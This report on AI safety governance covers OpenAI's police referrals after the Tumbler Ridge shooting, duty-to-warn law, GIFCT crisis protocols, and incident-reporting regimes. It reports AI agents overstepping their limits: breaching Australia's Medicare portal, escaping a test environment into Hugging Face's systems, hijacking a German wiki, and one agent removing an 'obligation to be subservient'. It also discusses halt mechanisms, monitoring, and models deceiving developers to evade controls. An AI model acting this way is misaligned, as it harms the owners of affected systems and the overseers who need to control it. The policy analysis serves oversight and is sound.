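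OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other describes a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities alleged that for two months he had talked to ChatGPT about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody and was freed on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

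The Brazilian case shows that a chatbot company can warn a foreign police force in time for it to act, but it doesn't show whether the man would have attacked anyone. The case also can't be one of the 200. The man was freed on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so he must have been detained around 20 June, before the quarter began.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators only his client's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If he is right, this is a serious weakness in the report. Without the replies, police can't tell whether a man raised a violent subject himself or was answering the chatbot's questions about a story. The company has a reason to leave the replies out, because they might embarrass it. The judge in the Tumbler Ridge cases called ChatGPT's responses to the shooter a central issue.

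OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months but has not committed to particular statistics. The first one, on July to December 2026, should appear early in 2027. OpenAI already publishes half-yearly counts of its child-safety reports and of government requests for data, so it could do the same for referrals to the police. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists only 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026. The police evidently don't often approach OpenAI first in an emergency, which makes its own decisions about when to contact them more important.

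### Three older duties

British Columbia's main claim draws on a Californian case about a therapist. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

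In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The legislature later limited this duty to cases where a patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Many other states adopted a similar duty, while some permit therapists to give a warning but don't require it.

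American law requires an online provider that learns of an apparent offence involving child-abuse material to report it to NCMEC, the national clearinghouse, which passes the report to the appropriate police force. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. Providers do not have to search for the material, partly because of the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. If the government compelled a company to search its users' files, a court might treat the company as an arm of the state and exclude the evidence it found.

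US banks must monitor their customers. A bank must file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves money laundering or certain other crimes. It normally has 30 days to file, and it must not tell the customer about the report.

| | Who reports | Threshold | Recipient | Legal protection |
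|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapists in California | Psychotherapists | Serious threat against an identifiable victim | The victim and the police | No liability after reasonable efforts to warn both |
| Child-abuse material | Online providers | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | NCMEC | Immunity from most lawsuits over a report |
| Suspicious transactions | Banks and other financial firms | Reason to suspect a crime, usually involving at least $5,000 | FinCEN | Immunity from civil suits over a report |
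| Violent chatbot users | OpenAI, under its own policy | Imminent and credible risk to others | Authorities OpenAI chooses | Unsettled |

The therapist's duty is the closest match in subject, because it also concerns what someone says in private about future violence. But its threshold would not clearly have covered Tumbler Ridge. A person who fantasises about shootings without naming anyone has not threatened an identifiable victim, although students at a particular school might count. Sharma notes that no court has applied such a duty to an AI company. Unlike an AI company, a therapist has met the patient, often many times, and is professionally trained to judge the danger.

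### Too many reports

A duty to report can overwhelm the people who receive the reports. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, more than 12,000 a day. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that the median bank heard back from law enforcement on about 4% of its reports. That figure may understate how useful the reports are, because the banks want lighter rules and investigators can use an old report without contacting the bank. Even so, banks evidently spend a lot of effort on reports that nobody follows up.

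*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts 2011) explains how fines can make banks' reports less useful. A bank's report is useful because it singles out a few transactions from millions. If the government fines banks heavily for missing a crime and never for reporting an innocent customer, they protect themselves by reporting almost everything, and the reports no longer help identify which transactions to investigate.

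The same incentive could apply to an AI company facing lawsuits like those over Tumbler Ridge. Suppose a report costs the company $1,000 in staff time, while failing to report someone who goes on to kill costs $100 million in damages. The company saves money by reporting every user whose chance of killing is higher than $1,000 divided by $100 million, or one in 100,000. The violence detector in the earlier illustration is right once in every thousand flags, which is 100 times that threshold, so the company would save money by forwarding every flag unread. This calculation leaves out the harm to innocent people who are reported, because the company doesn't pay for it.

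Child-abuse reports cover a narrower subject, but they also overwhelm the police. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel et al., 2024) draws on interviews with people at platforms, NCMEC and police forces. Officers struggled to work out which reports would lead them to a child in danger, partly because companies often left out important details. Reports about violent conversations would probably be even harder to rank, because an abuse photograph is itself evidence of a crime, but someone may write about violence only because they are upset.

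### How low the threshold should be

The victims' case for a low threshold begins with the fact that a missed attacker may kill eight people, while an unnecessary police visit is unpleasant. A company that considers someone too dangerous to use its product has also made a serious judgement. If it then bans the user and tells nobody, it may make things worse, because it loses sight of someone it had been able to watch and who may open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did.

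The police may also know things the company doesn't. According to the suits, as summarised in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026), police had already dealt with the shooter and removed firearms from her home. Suppose a company's upheld flags are right one time in twelve, so the odds that a flagged user is planning an attack are 1 to 11. If planners are 20 times as likely as other flagged users to have had guns removed from their home, a police record of such a removal raises the odds to 20 to 11, or almost two in three, a figure that neither the company nor the police could have reached alone.

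This is a good argument for sending borderline cases to someone who can check such records, but it doesn't prove that a report would have prevented the shooting. The police might have visited, found no weapon and no specific threat, and left, much as the campus police released Poddar. If the police already knew about her and her access to guns, some of the failure may also lie outside OpenAI.

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, objects to letting companies decide at all. He told Bond that the only people looking at the safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". The B.C. government (2026) has asked the federal government for clear reporting thresholds that would apply to every AI company in Canada.

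Civil libertarians focus on the people a low threshold would catch by mistake. If only one upheld flag in twelve is correct, most reports would send the police to someone who was planning nothing. Some of these people would be in a mental-health crisis, and a visit from armed officers can end in a death. People who are reported may never learn why the police came, and the report may stay on file. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but its policy describes no way to challenge a referral to the police.

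A low threshold for reporting could also deter people from seeking help. Someone who has violent thoughts may tell a chatbot because he is afraid to tell anyone else, and a good answer might persuade him to see a doctor. If he expects to be reported, he may say nothing or switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. The economist Griffin Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states with different rules for therapists and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. He attributes this to patients confiding less and therapists avoiding dangerous patients. Homicide rates have many causes, so the estimate is uncertain, but it is a reason to doubt that more warnings always reduce violence.

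The two sides are partly arguing about different recipients for a company's reports. If the first person to see a borderline report is a specialist who can check a few records and close the file, much of the civil-liberties case is weaker, while much of the victims' case still holds. The threshold for consulting such a specialist could be low even if the threshold for sending officers to someone's door is high. OpenAI's outside experts already do part of this job, but they advise the company and can't look up whether someone owns a gun.

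### What AI companies lack

Public authorities set the thresholds for the three older duties. California's courts and legislature set the one for therapists, Congress set the one for online providers, and the Treasury set the one for banks. Government examiners also check whether banks filed the required reports. OpenAI sets its own threshold and decides for itself whether it has complied. Banks also verify their customers' identities, and therapists usually know where their patients live. An AI company may have only a user's email address and rough location, which makes it harder to find the right police force or recognise someone who comes back under another name.

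The Stored Communications Act generally forbids the companies it covers to disclose users' messages, but lets them tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's policy on government requests uses similar language. The statute's exception fits a threat to attack a school tomorrow much better than a troubling pattern with no date, so a cautious lawyer has a reason to insist that the danger be imminent.

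The Act may not cover ChatGPT. The judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge conversations found that OpenAI had failed to show that it does. If it doesn't, the company has one less legal reason to stay silent, but it also loses the Act's protection for reports made in good faith. The child-abuse law borrows its definition of a provider from the same Act, so a firm ruling that the Act doesn't cover chatbots could also cast doubt on the duty under that law.

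A new law could settle these points by defining a threshold and protecting honest reports. It would have to avoid punishing companies for monitoring their users. OpenAI faces these lawsuits partly because its systems found the account, and a competitor that monitored nothing would have had no warning to pass on. A duty that depends only on what a company knows, like the one for child-abuse material, would require nothing of that competitor. The Tarasoff standard also covers what a competent therapist should have recognised, but there is no agreement yet on what a competent AI company should recognise.

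AI companies also have no equivalent of NCMEC for violent threats. A specialist centre could learn which reports turn out to matter and tell companies what to leave out. But it would need local records to judge most threats, so it would have to work with police forces around the world. Reporting threats can protect a school in Canada, but in a country that jails its critics, it could get a dissident arrested for writing angrily about a minister. OpenAI has not said which countries received its 200 referrals, so outsiders can't tell how it handles that risk.

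## Crisis protocols

A crisis protocol needs a trigger: an emergency with a clear start that someone notices in time to do something useful. The platforms' counter-terrorism alliance, GIFCT, activated its protocol on 11 February 2026, the day after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*. The shooting was clearly an emergency, but in June 2025 OpenAI's reviewers had only the future attacker's messages to judge.

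### From Christchurch to a standing protocol

On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched the live stream and that the first user report arrived 12 minutes after it ended. The company removed the original after about 4,000 views, but people had already copied it. In the first 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked 1.2 million of these during upload, so roughly 300,000 went online before Facebook removed them.

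Two months later, the governments and companies that joined Ardern's Christchurch Call promised, among other things, to develop ways of responding together when terrorist material spreads after an attack. The Call is voluntary and leaves the details to its members.

GIFCT's members worked out many of those details. According to GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework*, they modelled their first protocol on their response to the Christchurch attack. They first activated it in October 2019, after a gunman streamed his attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In September 2025, GIFCT replaced its earlier categories with three types of activation (GIFCT, 2025).

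| Type | What sets it off | Activations from January to 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator Content Incident | Footage or other material that the attacker made is spreading online | 7 |
| Digital Footprint Incident | The attacker was very active online but made no media of the attack | 6 |
| Incident Advisory | The facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end | 8 |

### The San Diego activation

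On 18 May 2026, two teenagers killed three people at the Islamic Center of San Diego and filmed the attack. GIFCT (2026) published a timetable of its response.

Members were already sharing information about the attack before GIFCT formally activated the protocol, as they do for many events that never lead to activation. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts 113 violent incidents about which GIFCT and its members shared information in 2025. GIFCT activated the protocol for 14 of them. The Operating Board, which includes member companies, has to make a formal decision when an attacker's own footage is spreading.

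GIFCT activated the protocol at 11:18 a.m. on 19 May, the day after the San Diego attack. It alerted all its members, its independent advisers and the American government, and posted a public notice 33 minutes later. Members could then add hashes of the footage to the shared database, and each company applied its own rules to any matches.

GIFCT ended the activation at 8:57 a.m. on 21 May, after almost 46 hours, based on the time since the attack and how often people were still trying to upload new versions. By then members had added about 110 distinct items to the database, and they could still add more afterward. After such activations, GIFCT holds debriefs where companies, officials and outside groups look for mistakes.

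Activation can be quicker than it was in San Diego. After an attack in Schongau, Germany, on 8 July, GIFCT activated the protocol the same day and informed the public eight minutes later, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026).

### How much footage gets through

These times measure how quickly GIFCT raised the alarm, not how quickly anyone removed the footage, and GIFCT's yearly figures don't measure removal speed either. At the end of 2025 its database held 119,764 hashes from a filmed murder in Udaipur, India, 90,772 from Christchurch and only three from a bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky. A low number could mean that companies stopped the footage before it spread, that few people wanted to share it, or that members missed most of the copies.

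A GIFCT working group addressed the problem in the *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023). The most useful figures would be the time from the first upload to the first shared hash, the time from that hash to removal on each service, and the number of views before removal. Without them, the best evidence comes from individual attacks.

In May 2022 a gunman streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, on Twitch. Twitch said it cut the stream less than two minutes after the shooting began, far faster than Facebook had responded to the Christchurch attack. Yet the Washington Post reported that one copy on Streamable, a smaller video site, received more than 3 million views before the site removed it. Streamable was not a member of GIFCT at the time but joined in 2024, according to GIFCT, which should help with the next attack. But X, where many people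 look for breaking news, left GIFCT in 2025 to concentrate on its own safety work.

No platform protocol could have addressed part of the problem in San Diego. CBS News' *Several people watched San Diego attack live on video calls, recordings show* reports that the gunmen streamed the attack over a private call on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. One viewer had joined the call about 20 minutes before the shooting started. She appears to have pointed a second phone's camera at the screen so that a friend on Discord could watch, and he recorded it. Another Discord user urged him to have her call the police, but the attack was over by the time he answered. The recording later appeared on sites that collect videos of real killings, which have little reason to cooperate with GIFCT.

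The protocol therefore seems useful for limiting an attacker's audience on the services most people use, but much less useful for stopping determined viewers or the attack itself. Limiting the audience still helps because attackers imitate one another. The San Diego gunmen, for example, called themselves "sons" of the Christchurch killer.

GIFCT reported seven activations in 2024 (its public list shows only five) and 14 in 2025. It had listed another 21 by 2 October 2026 and announced three more later that month. The broader criteria of September 2025 explain only part of this growth, because GIFCT had already activated the protocol eight times that year before it announced them. The count may rise because of more attacks, more attentive members or a lower threshold for activation, so we can't use it to judge whether the protocol is working better.

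### What could set off an AI protocol

An organisation can define an emergency by its consequences. European Union law, for instance, defines a large-scale cybersecurity incident as one that exceeds a member state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two member states. An organisation can also define an emergency by an event that people consider dangerous before they know its effects, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without permission. Defining emergencies by their consequences produces fewer false alarms, but it may delay the response too long when harm is fast or irreversible.

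How well either kind works depends on how the harm unfolds.

| Case | Who can see it start | What others need | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated video sets off a run on a bank | Anyone online | Hashes of the video and a prompt denial | Good |
| An AI agent breaks into an outside system | Often only the company running the agent | A halt, a warning and the agent's logs | Partial |
| A chatbot gradually worsens many users' mental health | Nobody, at any particular moment | Changes to the product | Poor |

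The bank case resembles Christchurch. Suppose an AI-generated video starts to spread on a Sunday evening, showing a finance minister announcing that a large bank has failed. The platforms can exchange hashes and label the copies, and the ministry can deny the story before the bank opens. If the company whose model made the video can identify it, the company can close the user's account and block similar requests. New versions of the video would need new hashes, but everyone involved would at least know that the emergency had started.

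AI companies can also use GIFCT's existing protocol after an attack. Five GIFCT members offered AI services at the end of 2025. When GIFCT activates the protocol, a chatbot company has a reason to search immediately for the attacker's accounts and preserve the conversations for the police. Like OpenAI's discovery of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, such a search can help investigators but happens too late to protect the victims.

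### An agent in someone else's system

The Medicare breach began early on 19 June 2026, when OpenAI's agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to Information Age, the agent then moved to Medicare's statistics portal, where it got the server to carry out instructions sent through the public page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

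Anyone watching the agent would have had good reason to stop it after the failed attempt on the institute, before it reached Medicare. The breach apparently exposed no patients' records, so a trigger based on consequences would probably have missed it. But nobody was watching closely enough for either kind of trigger to work, and OpenAI didn't warn the government until September.

The warning then went to an inbox that the responsible agency checked once a day, although the agency also had a round-the-clock security centre. Under GIFCT's protocol, by contrast, the alert goes directly to the affected government. Kobie (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. Hollingworth (2026) writes in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese also described the breach in a speech to the United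 Nations and complained to Sam Altman, and that three other government systems may have been compromised.

In July, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, published a notice about this on 24 July. In a separate incident five weeks before the notice, an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government system, but the government did not learn of it until almost seven weeks after the notice. A protocol could require a search for other breakouts whenever one is discovered, with a deadline for telling the owners of any affected systems.

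OpenAI responded to the July incident by pausing parts of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). In August its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, remained on hold while smaller training runs and tests continued. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

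OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Without it, a company that runs thousands of agents might struggle to find and stop the right one. But the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to detect a problem and decide how to respond. If a monitor detects an intrusion after ten minutes and the employee on duty takes five more to decide what to do, the agent will have been active for up to 15 minutes and 35 seconds. A faster shutdown would make almost no difference. For a breach like the one in June, the company would gain far more from earlier detection.

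A halt also can't retrieve data an agent has already sent elsewhere, and it doesn't work on a copy of a model on somebody else's computers. The company can stop its own agent without outside help, but the owner of the damaged system can do little until the company tells them. Companies have reasons to delay disclosure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed that a swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees.

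An AI protocol for such cases would therefore need a trigger inside the company and a way for outsiders to learn that someone had used it. Building the trigger is mostly an engineering problem, but informing outsiders probably requires a legal duty to report, because the company decides what they can see.

### Harm without a first day

Some harms build up without a single event like the failed attempt on the Australian institute. A chatbot might make many lonely people slightly more dependent on it every week without any one conversation standing out.

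A company could try to define the start of a crisis with a numerical threshold. Suppose it finds signs of severe dependence in 1,000 of every million users in a typical week, and it declares an emergency whenever the figure is 10% above the average of the previous four weeks. If the problem grows by 1% a week, each new figure will be only about 2.5% above that average. The company will never declare an emergency, although the number of people affected will double in about 16 months.

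Comparing each week with the original 1,000 would set off the alarm in the tenth week. That is a better rule, but the tenth week would differ little from the ninth, and there would be no obvious emergency step. Halting the chatbot would cut off millions of people who use it without trouble, and perhaps distress the dependent users most. The company would need to find out which features caused the harm and change them, which could take months, but it could start without declaring a crisis.

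GIFCT's Incident Advisory is partly meant for events with no obvious time limit, but it still starts with an act of violence, so it doesn't solve the problem of slow harms. Regular measurement and a duty to investigate bad trends seem more promising for these harms than any crisis protocol.

### Agreements written before the crisis

A protocol among companies can't settle what governments should do. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should write their agreements now and adopt them when a crisis makes it politically possible. They think binding global rules are nearly impossible at present because the United States has little incentive to constrain its own industry and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

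The proposal for a dormant AI agreement follows the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. American-led negotiators had a full draft of the amendment ready years before other governments were willing to adopt it. A dormant AI agreement would fix its purpose, main obligations and wording in advance. Governments could then pick the parts that suited the crisis, such as rules for an AI-assisted biological attack or for a failure in financial markets. Agreed red lines would describe unacceptable risks, and crossing one would activate a particular procedure, such as reporting the threat.

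Wilkinson and colleagues want each country to have formal crisis powers that take effect automatically when preset conditions are met. Officials could quickly demand data from companies, temporarily restrict how a system operates, and open emergency channels to other governments. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would get an official role in the response. Developers would build in kill switches, which shut a system down, and circuit breakers, which interrupt it when it starts to produce certain dangerous outputs.

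The paper bases its advice on three earlier crises. After the financial crash of 2008, governments created new international rules for banks. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to harm shared by every major power, existing institutions, agreement about the facts, and concentrated authority. After the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, countries strengthened their cybersecurity agencies. The COVID-19 pandemic was larger than either, yet it left few lasting arrangements for handling the next global emergency, because governments disputed where the virus came from, distrusted experts and blamed one another.

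Three cases chosen for their lessons can't establish which conditions are necessary, but they give a reason to doubt that an early AI crisis would lead to a global agreement. In the Medicare breach, an American company's agent harmed Australia, so the two governments did not share the damage equally. But the breach did lead Australia to set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and it gave the government a stronger argument for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

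The proposals are also more specific about powers than about triggers. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest adding AI to national risk registers, which list the emergencies governments prepare for. They recognise that someone must detect the trigger, and that authorities can't see inside most AI systems because the systems run on private computers. As a stopgap, Chatham House suggests that outsiders watch for unusual behaviour through ordinary user interfaces. That might reveal a public chatbot that had started to give dangerous advice, but it would not have revealed the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was running internally.

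### Emergency powers and their limits

Governments often keep emergency powers longer than they intended and use them on people they did not originally have in mind. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. Within weeks, the police had put about two dozen climate activists under house arrest. Parliament extended the emergency six times. It lasted two years and ended only after a new law had made several of its powers permanent.

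A government with the power to restrict AI systems could be tempted to use it against a company it disliked or a chatbot that criticised it. The June export controls on Anthropic's models had already cut off every customer. An order like that could also cause the kind of crisis it is meant to prevent. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that if the main AI providers failed at the same time, the banks, hospitals and food distributors that depended on them could fail too. Ordering those providers to shut down would have much the same effect.

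Emergency powers could also discourage companies from looking for problems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. If every such discovery led to an automatic shutdown, a company might search less thoroughly.

Supporters can reply that officials act in emergencies whether or not a suitable law exists, as the Commerce Department did in June. A statute could specify who may give an order, on what evidence and for how long. Wilkinson and colleagues want judicial limits and strict transparency for this reason, and say they don't want emergency powers that escape democratic control.

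This reply is a convincing argument for having a law, but it doesn't settle how easily officials should be able to use it. That should depend on how much a false alarm costs and whether the action can be reversed. Suppose only one alarm in a hundred is real. If stopping a single job costs $5,000, a company spends $500,000 for each real emergency it interrupts, which may be worth it. If taking a whole model offline costs $50 million, the same alarms cost $5 billion for each real emergency. A company can reasonably let software stop one suspicious agent, but a government should need strong evidence before it withdraws a model that millions of people use, and a judge's approval soon afterwards.

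The same law should say how an emergency ends. GIFCT can close an activation when people stop trying to upload the footage, usually within a day or two. An AI company has no measure that simple after a breakout. It might have to show that it has found out what its agents did, told the owners of every affected system and fixed the fault. Work could then resume in stages, as it did at OpenAI in August, when smaller training runs continued while the largest waited. A government restriction could lapse on a fixed date unless a court agreed to extend it.

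## Incident reporting

Companies can avoid repeating another company's emergency only if somebody tells them what went wrong. Aviation has a long record of sharing this information well. Its methods rely on the learning condition, which requires failures to be frequent enough to study and mild enough to survive. Escapes by AI agents from their test environments now meet both parts, but many other AI harms do not.

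### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines in October had foreshadowed the crash, but United had shared the details only within the company.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines and pilots, opened a reporting programme the following May. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the programme received no reports in six months. The FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, and the airline pilots' union told the agency that someone else had to receive the reports. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to do so.

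Suppose a pilot misreads a sign and turns onto the wrong taxiway, but no one is hurt. She sends NASA a report within ten days. Two analysts screen it within five working days, and one may phone her for more detail. They then send back the strip of the form with her name on it as proof that she filed, and destroy the original. If the sign is confusing, they send the airport an alert without her name.

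If the FAA learns of her mistake some other way, it will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and that the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years. This waiver gives her a reason to report, and because her details are destroyed, nobody can later leak them or demand them in court. Since the waiver excludes accidents, an airline can't use a confidential report to escape the consequences of a crash.

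By the end of 2023, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System had received 2,068,784 reports, including 106,087 that year, and had issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. An alert in 2023 led Los Angeles airport to plan a larger painted X on a confusing stretch of pavement. NASA cannot order such changes, so the system depends on airports and the FAA to act on its alerts.

Airlines must report serious accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. The board cannot punish anyone either, but it examines the wreckage and recordings itself. It establishes the causes of a few events in depth, while the ASRS collects a very large number of brief accounts that NASA mostly does not verify.

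### Lessons from nine industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It examines who reports, to whom, about what, and what happens next. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed systems and did not weigh costs against benefits, so their comparison is better evidence about how to design a system than about whether AI needs one.

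Companies usually file mandatory reports with a regulator, which can act on them and so hold companies answerable for harm. An agency without that power tends to receive more voluntary reports, because people have less to fear from it. Wei and Heim found that few systems try both to hold companies answerable and to encourage voluntary reports, and suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems. They add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make the regulators themselves look bad.

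The threshold for reporting needs careful wording. Some American states exempted companies from reporting breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. If the threshold is too low, the agency receives more reports than it can read.

Most of the evidence from incident reporting comes from near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A system that accepted only reports of major harm would have discarded more than 99% of the reports, including many with the same causes as the major incidents.

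Someone also has to investigate the reports, change something and check whether the change worked. American railways copied the ASRS, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later withdrew because they thought the system was ineffective.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI would follow aviation's example rather than the railways'. AI companies compete fiercely and guard technical details that others would need in order to learn. Pilots' unions help run some of aviation's voluntary programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions.

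The FAA can offer pilots a waiver because it licenses them, but nobody licenses AI engineers. An engineer who accidentally connects a test to the internet is more likely to fear her employer than a regulator. A confidential reporting system for AI would therefore need companies to promise not to punish honest mistakes, or a law that stopped them from doing so.

### Public databases

Volunteers and researchers have begun recording AI incidents without waiting for governments. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database, which was modelled on aviation incident databases and already held more than 1,000 reports. One later entry concerns a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. The OECD runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents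 Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) appeared within days of the Hugging Face break-in.

These databases help show what kinds of harm occur, but they are much less useful for finding causes because, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out, they have nothing like aviation's specialist investigators. To explain why an agent broke into a server, a researcher would want its instructions, the tools and permissions it had, and a log of each step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the developer can collect this information, whereas the databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered.

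### What the law requires

Three sets of rules for the most advanced models require, or soon will require, companies to tell a government about serious incidents. The EU's AI Act is the broadest. Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the details. Companies that don't sign the code must still report, but can show compliance in another way. A separate article of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for such systems until at least December 2027.

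California and New York use a narrower idea, the "critical safety incident". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
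- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without hurting anyone, so it is the closest the law comes to covering near misses.

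New York's RAISE Act, as amended by *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies these definitions but sets a much shorter deadline.

| | EU code of practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| What they report | Deaths; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | The four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California |
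| To whom | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How soon | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it happened |
| In force | Duty since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

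Both states also give a company 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU code is the only one of the three to set deadlines for follow-up reports. Companies must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025). The reports must include a root cause analysis. California law lets a company amend its first report but does not require it to find out why the incident happened.

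The public will learn little from the American reports. CalMatters (2025) points out that nobody can obtain California's through a public records request. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027, and New York will do so a year later. A large developer that fails to report in California faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue, since the law defines large developers as those with revenue above $500 million.

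California's definition did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the break-in triggered none of the law's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. New York's law uses the same definition, so it would probably not have required disclosure either. The EU code could cover such a break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, though the company would make the first judgement about how serious it was.

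OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models still in training or testing. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but probably not an agent that misused a public website.

### What the companies have disclosed

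In one case of misuse, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on the site, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

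OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode similar to examples of misbehaviour it had already published. In its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and it promised to write one.

OpenAI disclosed the first six cases under the new framework on 16 September, along with a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In one case, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June. The latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these critical but had taken months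 to discover and disclose them (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

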